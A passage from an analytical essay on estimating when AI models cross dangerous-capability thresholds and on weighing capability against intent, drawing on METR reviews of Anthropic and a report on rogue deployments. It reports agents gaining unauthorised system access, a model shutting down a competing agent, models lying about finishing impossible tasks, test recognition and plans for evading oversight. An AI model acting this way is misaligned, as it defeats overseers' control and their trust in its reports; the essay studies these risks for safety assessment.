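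Allowing for that error can change the answer a great deal. Let $m$ and $c$ be the logarithms of the best estimates of the capability and the threshold, and let $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_C$ be the standard deviations of their errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the capability has reached the threshold is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{m-c}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_C^2}}\right),$$

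where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

The rough model used earlier gave a central projection of 7 hours for April 2026 and a 97.5th percentile just under 16 hours. If danger began at exactly 40 hours, the chance of the time horizon reaching that threshold would be less than 1 in 50,000. But if 40 hours is only a best guess, and the true threshold has a 95% chance of lying between 10 and 160 hours, the chance is about 1 in 60. The 40 hours and the range around it are invented, but a forecaster in this position would learn more from studying where danger begins than from refining the time horizon estimate.

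### From a test score to expected harm

Task length in hours does not measure harm, and companies describe their thresholds in different terms. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking refers to an outcome, additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. Its "High" level includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and its "Critical" level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, and proposes expected harm as a common unit for misuse.

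*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes such a translation for biology. It starts from a test result in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also assumes significant results in a second study, of the operational side of an attack. Using historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events, the report estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage.

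If the 10,000 deaths are the expected result of the 0.5-percentage-point increase in probability, an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 2 million people. The damage works out to $12 million per death. The estimated harm is proportional to both the increase in probability and the size of the epidemic, so a tenfold error in either one changes the estimate tenfold. The step from ability to attack is probably the weakest, because a laboratory test cannot measure how many people who could make a pathogen would try to use it. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median ranges, but every forecast was highly uncertain.

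For each type of hacking attack $j$, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year $N_j$, the probability $P_j$ that an attempt succeeds, and the average harm per success $h_j$.

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

The harm AI adds is this product's value with AI minus its value without AI, summed over all types of attack. They then multiply this harm by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. Public access through an API, which lets outside software use the model, counts as 1. Restricted access counts as less, and publishing the weights can count as more because attackers can remove the safeguards.

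An attack has several phases that must all succeed, so $P_j$ is the product of their probabilities of success. If each of five phases has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack has a 33% chance. Raising each phase to 90% increases this to 59%. Modest help throughout an attack can therefore add more harm than a test of any single phase would suggest.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the capability level of Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year. If cybercrime causes only $100 billion of damage, the low end of the interval, public release would still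 add about $13 billion, and the developer would need to cut exposure to 7.5%. The target for restricted access therefore depends heavily on the damage estimate, though the conclusion that public release would add more than $1 billion is fairly robust to it.

The release factors are the weakest numbers. Anterola and colleagues chose them without measurements of how often attackers get past identity checks or monitoring. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's SB-53, which applies it to a single incident, but they compare it with a year's total. A thousand attacks that each cost $1 million would reach the threshold without any catastrophe. They acknowledge both problems and present the result as an illustration.

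When they applied the same method to biology, they found the evidence too limited to support a threshold. GovAI's report nevertheless gives a number. The two positions are compatible because an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can help a government decide whether to prepare, even though an auditor could not use it to decide whether a company had broken a rule.

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed trigger for hacking on completing a task rather than on dollars. Stronger safeguards would be due once a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, using a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did this in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while no model released before 2026 had done it. They also require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter. This requirement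 fails because the lower end of the interval they use is above zero after any success, even one in ten attempts.

A planner who wants an upper bound needs the upper end of the confidence interval. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, and Anterola and colleagues put its success rate below 5%. But ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, and GPT-5.5's measured rate was 20%. On this evidence alone, Claude Opus 4.6 could have been as capable as GPT-5.5, the later model that set off the trigger.

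### What a verdict commits its author to

An evaluator has to turn these overlapping ranges into a verdict that someone can act on. Companies word their verdicts differently, but most fit one of four categories.

| Verdict | Position of the estimate | What its author claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | The upper bound is below the threshold | The chance of a crossing is below a small, stated figure |
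| Cannot be ruled out | The upper bound reaches the threshold | The chance of a crossing is too high to dismiss |
| Probably reached | The central estimate is above the threshold | A crossing is more likely than not |
| Reached | The lower bound is above the threshold | The capability exists |

The bounds in the table should include the uncertainty about the threshold. An evaluator should also give the strongest verdict that the evidence supports. If a model has probably reached a threshold, reporting only that this "cannot be ruled out" is accurate but will mislead most readers.

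A verdict of "ruled out" requires the most from the tests, because whoever issues it vouches for the elicitation as well as the score. A single strong hidden ability would prove it wrong. The verdict also expires. For example, METR's conclusion about OpenAI covered six months, and a developer that releases a better model after that needs a new one. A verdict of "reached" requires less testing because a fair demonstration can settle it, but a company that announces it also accepts whatever its policy requires at that level.

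On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it designated Astra its first Critical model. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. Only the September designation claimed that Astra had the capability, so the August announcement would not have been wrong if further tests had shown that Astra lacked it. Yet the stricter controls started in August, so they could protect the model while OpenAI was still measuring its abilities.

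A critic can fairly object that "cannot rule out" gives no probability, since it could describe a 3% chance or a 60% chance. The statement can also become true without any change in the model, because the tests have become too easy. Anthropic, for example, wrote in its August risk report that it did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, but that it had lowered its confidence in that judgment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026).

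A precautionary trigger, however, does not need an exact probability. With the 5% trigger from the earlier example, safeguards are worthwhile whether the chance is 10% or 60%. Similarly, the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release under the ordinary safeguards only if the company could show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so the company could not wait for proof of danger before adding safeguards.

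This reply is convincing for one safeguard with one trigger, but it fails when readers have several possible responses. A 10% chance may justify better security but not a halt to development. The reply also assumes that the evaluator has chosen a trigger probability. An evaluator without a precise estimate of the chance can still answer the objection by stating that trigger probability, for example "we cannot put the chance below 5%".

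### Has Anthropic doubled its own pace?

Expected harm is hard to calculate for automated AI research, because faster research could make many dangers worse. Anterola and colleagues therefore use a rate instead. They measure progress, establish a baseline trend, and test whether a new model breaks it. Anthropic's threshold works similarly, and METR's report of 5 November 2026 provides the best public data for comparing a company with that threshold.

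*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the current wording of the threshold. Anthropic meets it if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and also double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such contributions. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

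The baseline has changed. In an earlier version, described in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic compared growth in effective training compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) to the average from 2018 to early 2024. A company can have doubled its pace by one of these definitions but not another.

METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that their scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year brings as much progress as about 23 months did before. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

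The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the whole rate of progress. The pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, an increase of 0.9. AI's share of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. But the policy refers to progress "without" AI, which suggests dividing the actual pace by the pace without AI. The other 20% of the increase would have raised the pace to 1.18 times its old level even without AI, and 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6.

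| What is compared with 2 | Best estimate | At the ends of METR's interval | Rough chance of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole acceleration | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | 40% |
| Old pace plus AI's share of the excess | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 20% |
| Present pace divided by the pace without AI | 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.1 | 4% |

The chances in the last column assume that the error is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a spread taken from the upper half of METR's interval, and that the 80% is exact. They are far too precise to quote as forecasts, but they show that how the threshold is read can matter as much as the measurement. The wording gives some support to more than one row, because Anthropic compares itself with a world without AI's help but requires automation to explain only a substantial part of the doubling. All three intervals include 2, so no reading rules out a crossing.

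That interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

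Some of the remaining errors could make the estimate too high or too low. Infobae reports that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make the later pace look faster. If the normal pace was 10% higher, the factor of 1.9 shrinks to 1.7. The index also favours tasks that a program can check. But the estimate could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research and progress speeds up again.

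Anthropic's own estimates had been rising. Mowshowitz notes that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and of about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. "At least 1.5" is a lower bound, so readers could not tell from it whether the factor had passed 2. Outsiders who relied on released models would also have underestimated the current pace.

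Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project thought a doubling was likely. Cotra thinks the company has probably already crossed the threshold, which goes further than METR's verdict on the models of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considered it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they had not. These views can all be right, because they concern dates about three months apart in a period of fast change.

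The August risk report also shows how a public verdict can omit uncertainty. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement may have been correct, but readers would take it to mean that a factor above 2 had been ruled out, which the private version does not support.

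Anthropic changed its assessment soon after METR's report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the threshold, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

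The two statements are consistent, because the policy lets Anthropic count the threshold as met based on what it expects. This rule is sensible because benchmark scores can prove that research has sped up only after it has done so. But "expect" has the same weakness as "cannot rule out" unless the company attaches a number to it. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

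Reaching the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop, but it does commit the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these goals include recording critical development work and using AI to watch for security threats from both staff and AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following those on its own. Judging early that the threshold has been reached is easier to defend when it leads to measures like those in the roadmap, because a false alarm is then much less disruptive than one that causes a halt.

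On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic's own documents record either date. It also notes that Anthropic's October filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the 10 November verdict cannot be the only cause of the delay.

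### Verdicts that readers cannot check

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

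That is a serious reason, but it leaves outside readers unable to examine most of the evidence for the 80%, the most important step in the calculation. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. With the same 0.9 and a share of 50%, the result would be 1.45 instead of 1.7. The redacted evidence included forecasts for future models, which matter directly because a company can meet the threshold by expecting to reach it.

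Readers can still ask whether METR is competent, whether it stands to gain from a particular answer, and whether it discloses views that differ from its own. Its refusal of payment and its openness about disagreement within its team count in its favour. But readers who rely on this kind of trust can only accept or reject the verdict as a whole. They can't use it to accept the benchmark estimate but reject the attribution, or to notice a mistake that METR missed. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing one range based on the public evidence alone and another based on all the evidence. The difference would show how much readers have to take on trust.

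A verdict that reviewers agree with can also be poorly supported. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. Besides the problems with the staff survey described earlier, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and each answer made up about 6% of the 16-person survey.

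METR agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Such evidence can show in hindsight that releasing the model was safe, but it could not have justified the decision when Anthropic made it. A risk report should therefore contain enough evidence to support its conclusion at the time of the decision, and an outside reviewer should judge the conclusion and the argument for it separately, as METR did here.

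### A duty to give dates

Planners can't learn from an assessment of today's model when a later model will cross the next threshold. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, have to forecast this. They define tiers of risk and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies have to justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

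Such an estimate would supply the date that Anthropic's filing lacks. But a company can satisfy the duty without choosing a particular probability, so one company might give its median date and another the earliest date it considers plausible. A regulator who compared the two would mistake a difference in caution for a difference in progress. If regulators asked every company for its median date and the date by which it puts the chance of reaching the threshold at 5%, they could compare the answers and start preparing before the threshold was likely to be crossed.

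## Bringing intent back into the estimate

A model that has crossed a capability threshold causes harm only if a person misuses it or it acts dangerously on its own. People who decide how much to spend on protection therefore also need an estimate of intent, even if evaluators keep it separate from the technical estimate, as American analysts did for Iran's nuclear program in 2007. The evidence about intent is patchy and differs for misusers, models and developers.

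### How many people would try

AI companies see some misuse directly because they monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company identified and stopped, and adds that criminals continually look for ways around its safeguards. Such cases show that some people want to use AI for serious crimes, but they give only a minimum number, because a company can't count the people whose misuse it fails to detect or those who misuse a downloaded model on their own computers.

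Forecasters have only a few historical cases of attacks meant to kill many people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s but apparently killed nobody with them. In 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was an Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years. The cult had the intent but lacked the biological skill, so AI help would matter far more to a group like that than to the scientist.

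No lone terrorist has started an epidemic in the past 50 years, but such cases are too rare for that record to establish a rate. Even if the yearly probability were 6%, 50 years without one would occur about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). GovAI's starting figure of 0.1% a year is far below 6%, so it depends heavily on judgment about how many people want to start an epidemic and how many of them could.

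Suppose $N$ people want to carry out an attack in a given year, and each has the skill to do it with probability $s$. If their skills are independent, the chance that at least one of them can do it is $1-(1-s)^N$. With ten such people and a 1% chance each, that is about 10%. If AI raises each person's chance by 10 percentage points, the increase GovAI assumed for undergraduates, it rises to about 69%, although nobody's intentions have changed. The ten people and the 1% are invented, and someone with the skill may still give up or make a mistake. But the example shows why a single "probability of intent" is a poor measure for misusers. Somebody somewhere almost certainly has the intent, so forecasters need to know how many people do and how skilled they are.

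A misuser also needs a model that cooperates. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some computer-use tests, and that they knowingly gave a little help to efforts toward chemical weapons. A model's behaviour can therefore change what misusers can do, even if its ability stays the same.

### What a model tends to do

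The easiest way to measure a model's propensities is to describe a situation to it and rate its response, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that these responses don't show how safely the model behaves across real deployments.

*PropensityBench* (2025) instead tests models as agents with tools. It finds that general capability is a poor predictor of propensity. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, had a much lower propensity for dangerous actions than most models that ranked above it in general ability. Models also scored worse in hacking and self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves) than in other areas, so one overall score would hide important differences.

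Evaluators can't score every propensity like an ability, where more is better. A model that takes too many risks is dangerous, but one that takes too few may never finish its work. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) therefore model the probability of success as a curve that is high when a propensity lies within an "ideal band" and lower on either side. They raised and lowered the propensities of six model families and measured how this affected task performance. Capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than capability alone.

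There is also evidence from outside such experiments. During security tests in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what their developers intended and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

The frequency of this behaviour depends on whether evaluators count all runs or only those in which a similar situation arises. Anthropic first found three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, or about one run in 23,500. But when the company later rebuilt a similar situation as a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Both figures can be right because the situation is rare. If it came up once in 20,000 runs, an 80% rate would produce one harmful run in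 25,000. A forecaster has to estimate both how often a model will meet such situations and what it will do in them, and wider use can very quickly change how often they arise.

Task difficulty also affects how often models misbehave. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that models cheat at very high rates mainly when their tasks are extremely hard or impossible. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the model before it. If people give agents harder work as the agents improve, bad behaviour could become more common even if each model's underlying tendencies stay the same.

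According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, partly because of evidence of this kind from tests of Claude Mythos 5. In one experiment, the model shut down another agent that was competing with it for resources.

### Whether the developer keeps building

A capability forecast usually assumes that the developer keeps working. Suppose a threshold is three doublings of the time horizon away, and each doubling takes 120 days of uninterrupted development, so the technical distance is 360 days. A complete stop of $s$ days moves the calendar date to $360+s$ days from now but leaves the technical distance unchanged.

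The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after one of them gained unauthorised internet access, and resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If all progress had stopped for those 11 days, OpenAI's time horizon on any later date would be about 6% shorter than without the pause. Anthropic decided on a longer delay, moving a training run from November to January. Two months without any progress would make the horizon about 30% shorter.

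Both figures probably overstate the effect, because a halt in training doesn't stop all research. Staff can still improve algorithms or plan the next run, so some of the remaining technical work gets done during the pause. Other companies may also carry on, so a pause at one developer may not change the earliest date for the whole industry.

A forecast is harder to use if it includes the chance of a pause in a single probability. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of reaching a threshold by a certain date if it keeps working and a 1% chance if it pauses, and the chance of a pause is 40%. The overall chance is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%, or 3.4%. A government that sees only this figure can't tell what to do once the developer announces its decision. The 5% remains useful whatever the developer decides. The Rumsfeld Commission's five-year estimate similarly started from a decision whose date nobody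 knew.

An upper bound should be conditional on the developer building as fast as it can. Assuming the past pace could set the bound too low, because a company can spend more or move staff from other projects. In his commentary on the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation looks alarming, but he stresses that the companies could choose to stop, or others could stop them. That is a good reason to treat the extrapolation as conditional, though it doesn't make the fast case less plausible if nobody chooses to stop.

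### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) is the most developed attempt to assess a model's ability and intent together. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

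METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) divides the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings under each.

| Part | Question | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could agents take? | Agents were strong at software projects whose results are cheap to check, and much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary |
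| Motive | Would they attempt such actions? | Agents routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks, but METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed despite safeguards? | Monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied |

The motive METR had in mind is fairly mundane. As 80,000 Hours explains, training rewards models for appearing to solve a task, and an agent short of computing power may be more likely to succeed if it takes some without permission. METR looked at reported incidents, cheating in its own tests and the incentives that training creates, but gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment.

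METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The conclusion about large deployments rests only on the agents' lack of means. Agents could not have carried out a large deployment, so METR did not have to show that they lacked the motive for one. This makes the argument simple, but it also makes it depend on the factor that was changing fastest. When METR published the report on 19 May, the assessment was 64 days out of date. At one doubling every four months, time horizons would have grown by about 45% in that period.

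Some of the evidence about means is also thin. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic wrote 16 good and 16 bad plans for evading oversight, and the company's best internal models could barely tell them apart. That is encouraging, but with only 32 plans, a model that classified exactly half correctly could have a true success rate of about two-thirds, at 95% confidence. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000, and earned nothing in four attempts. Its poor business judgment suggests poor strategic judgment in general, but the test didn't measure its ability to hide from an investigation.

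METR discloses several limits on its independence. Any company could leave without public notice before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether another company took part and withdrew. Companies could redact private information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider important to the assessment, and it avoided comparisons between companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, whereas OpenAI did have that right for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

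*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier assessment with a similar structure, drew on evidence about both capabilities and propensities. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. According to Anthropic (2025), the evidence was strongly reassuring about plans that require a model to work reliably and undetected for a long time, but less so about other routes to harm. Neither this report nor METR's quantified its parts.

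### Combining the probabilities

Suppose an evaluator does have numbers, with a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability and a 10% chance that someone intends to use it. If $C$ stands for capability and $I$ for intent, the chance of both is

$$P(C \cap I) = P(C)\times P(I \mid C),$$

where $P(I \mid C)$ is the probability of intent if the capability exists. If the two are independent, this is the same 10%, and the answer is 3%.

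Without any knowledge of how they are related, an evaluator can say only that

$$\max\bigl(0,\;P(C)+P(I)-1\bigr) \;\le\; P(C \cap I) \;\le\; \min\bigl(P(C),\,P(I)\bigr).$$

The joint chance here is between 0 and 10%. It is zero if intent occurs only in models without the capability, and 10% if intent occurs only in models with it, in which case a third of the capable models would also have the intent to use it. The joint chance would be 4.6% if intent were twice as likely with the capability as without it, and 6.8% if it were five times as likely.

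An upper-bound forecast should therefore use 10%, the smaller of the two probabilities, instead of their product, unless the evaluator has evidence about how the two are related. Taking the smaller one also works when the 30% and the 10% are themselves upper bounds.

There are good reasons to expect capability and intent to be dependent. A capability may attract misusers, because people who would not bother with a hopeless plan may try one that looks feasible. In the past, the public may have been safer because skilled people were less likely to intend harm, since those who can make dangerous pathogens usually have careers and freedom to lose. AI weakens that protection if it gives the skill to people who already intend harm.

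The same training can change both a model's ability and its propensity. Rewarding success makes a model better at hard tasks, but it also reinforces cheating if the model cheats and nobody notices. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) warns that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models get larger, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a sudden change in capabilities and propensities as a limitation of its analysis.

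Other evidence suggests that dangerous behaviour depends little on capability, or even falls as capability rises. *PropensityBench* found almost no connection between general capability and dangerous behaviour, and in Anthropic's reconstructed test the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, far less often than Claude Mythos 5. But comparing today's models on general ability doesn't show how a future model will behave if it gains a specific dangerous skill. Because the direction of the relationship is uncertain, it is more honest to report the range than the product.

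Multiplying becomes more misleading as the number of factors grows. Suppose an evaluator gives means, motive and opportunity a 10% chance each. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. But the three estimates may all depend on the same tests. Say there is a 90% chance that the tests work, in which case each factor has a 5% probability, and a 10% chance that the model hides its real behaviour, in which case each has a 55% probability. Each factor still has an average probability of 10%. The chance of all three, however, is

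$$0.9 \times 0.05^3 + 0.1 \times 0.55^3 \approx 1.7\%,$$

which is about 17 times the product. Almost all of the risk comes from the unlikely case in which the tests fail, and multiplying the averages makes that case disappear.

This could matter for Anthropic's August risk report, which argues for low risk through a series of claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. A model with stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes could undermine all three claims at once, because it could hide its goals from tests and its actions from monitors. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation. Anyone who turned the claims into probabilities and multiplied them would have to account for it separately.

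### Should evaluators report capability alone?

Given these difficulties, an evaluator might publish the capability estimate and leave intent out. METR's November 2025 forecast for OpenAI largely did this, since it did not assess the model's alignment. The mathematical justification is that if harm requires the capability, the chance of harm can't exceed the chance that the capability exists, whatever anyone intends.

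Propensity is also much harder to verify than ability, because one fair success proves that a model has an ability, but no number of well-behaved runs proves that it will always behave well. After 10,000 tests without a harmful action, a rate of 0.03% is still possible at 95% confidence, and at that rate a million runs would include about 300 harmful ones. The tests also may not represent ordinary use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned its models recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Test recognition weakens evidence about propensity more than evidence about ability, because a model that recognises a test can easily behave well but can't demonstrate a skill it lacks.

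Outsiders have even less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the company's argument was coherent but had no independent evidence of how its models behave.

Finally, propensity can change with the instructions. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that Claude Opus 4.7 had no authorisation, the model went ahead much less often. Further training can change propensity even more, as it did when OpenAI trained away nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's refusals. A reassuring propensity result for a downloadable model is therefore no evidence of how the model would behave after an attacker retrained it.

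The argument against reporting capability alone is that it exaggerates the danger and will soon stop being informative. In the example above, the capability-only estimate is 30%, but the true chance of capability and intent together is at most 10%. Similarly, according to METR's review, Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a capability threshold but posed little risk of catastrophe.

*PropensityBench* calls propensity a separate axis of evaluation, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that it plays a central role in safety outcomes. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says that until 2026 it hardly mattered whether an AI system might want to start a rogue deployment, because models were too unreliable to do it well. That reason has weakened, so evaluators now have to examine what models tend to do and how well companies guard against it. Tests of a model alone can't measure the company's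 safeguards.

METR's results support him. Agents at all four companies plausibly had the means to start a small rogue deployment, so a report on that capability alone would not distinguish between the companies. Evaluators can choose a harder threshold, as METR did when it asked how robust a deployment would be, but models may soon cross that one too. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 would look much alike in a capability report, although one took harmful actions far more often than the other in Anthropic's test.

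I find the case for measuring propensity convincing, but the evidence about propensity isn't yet good enough to lower a published upper bound. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, for example, compares the model with human experts on several biology tests, but its section on propensities contains only one assessment, of honesty. Multiplying a capability estimate by a propensity estimate based on results like these would lower a fairly well-supported number using a poorly supported one.

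How much weight to give a model's propensity also depends on the decision. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, the model's good behaviour should count for almost nothing, because users can train it away. The same applies to decisions about defences that take years to build, because several generations of models will replace the tested one before the defences are ready. Propensity matters much more when a company decides how closely to monitor its own agents next month, because it controls their instructions and training and can quickly tighten the monitoring if their behaviour changes. Even then, the company should lower its risk estimate only a little for good behaviour in tests and raise it considerably for harmful behaviour in real use.

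## Putting the estimate into words, numbers and charts

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, because he and his staff had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds.

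Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text what odds they had in mind. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that one had been thinking of 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest of odds in between, although they had all agreed on the same phrase. At 20%, preparing for an attack is worthwhile if being caught unprepared is more than five times as bad as preparing. At 80%, being caught unprepared only has to be more than 1.25 times as bad.

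Kent and a colleague tried to fix this with a chart that assigned odds to each phrase. Their first version had 11 phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so they cut it to five. They also reserved the word "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it because "serious possibility" had suggested odds without specifying them.

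Kent's list of synonyms for "possible" includes "could", "may" and "might". Under his rule, a "could" estimate gives no likelihood, and neither does a company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability. Kent thought such statements were useful for prompting contingency plans, as long as analysts did not make so many that readers paid less attention to them. Wark surveyed 240 analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement on the meaning of "probable", but none on "possible" or on many of the verbs that analysts use to suggest odds.

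### The same words on three scales

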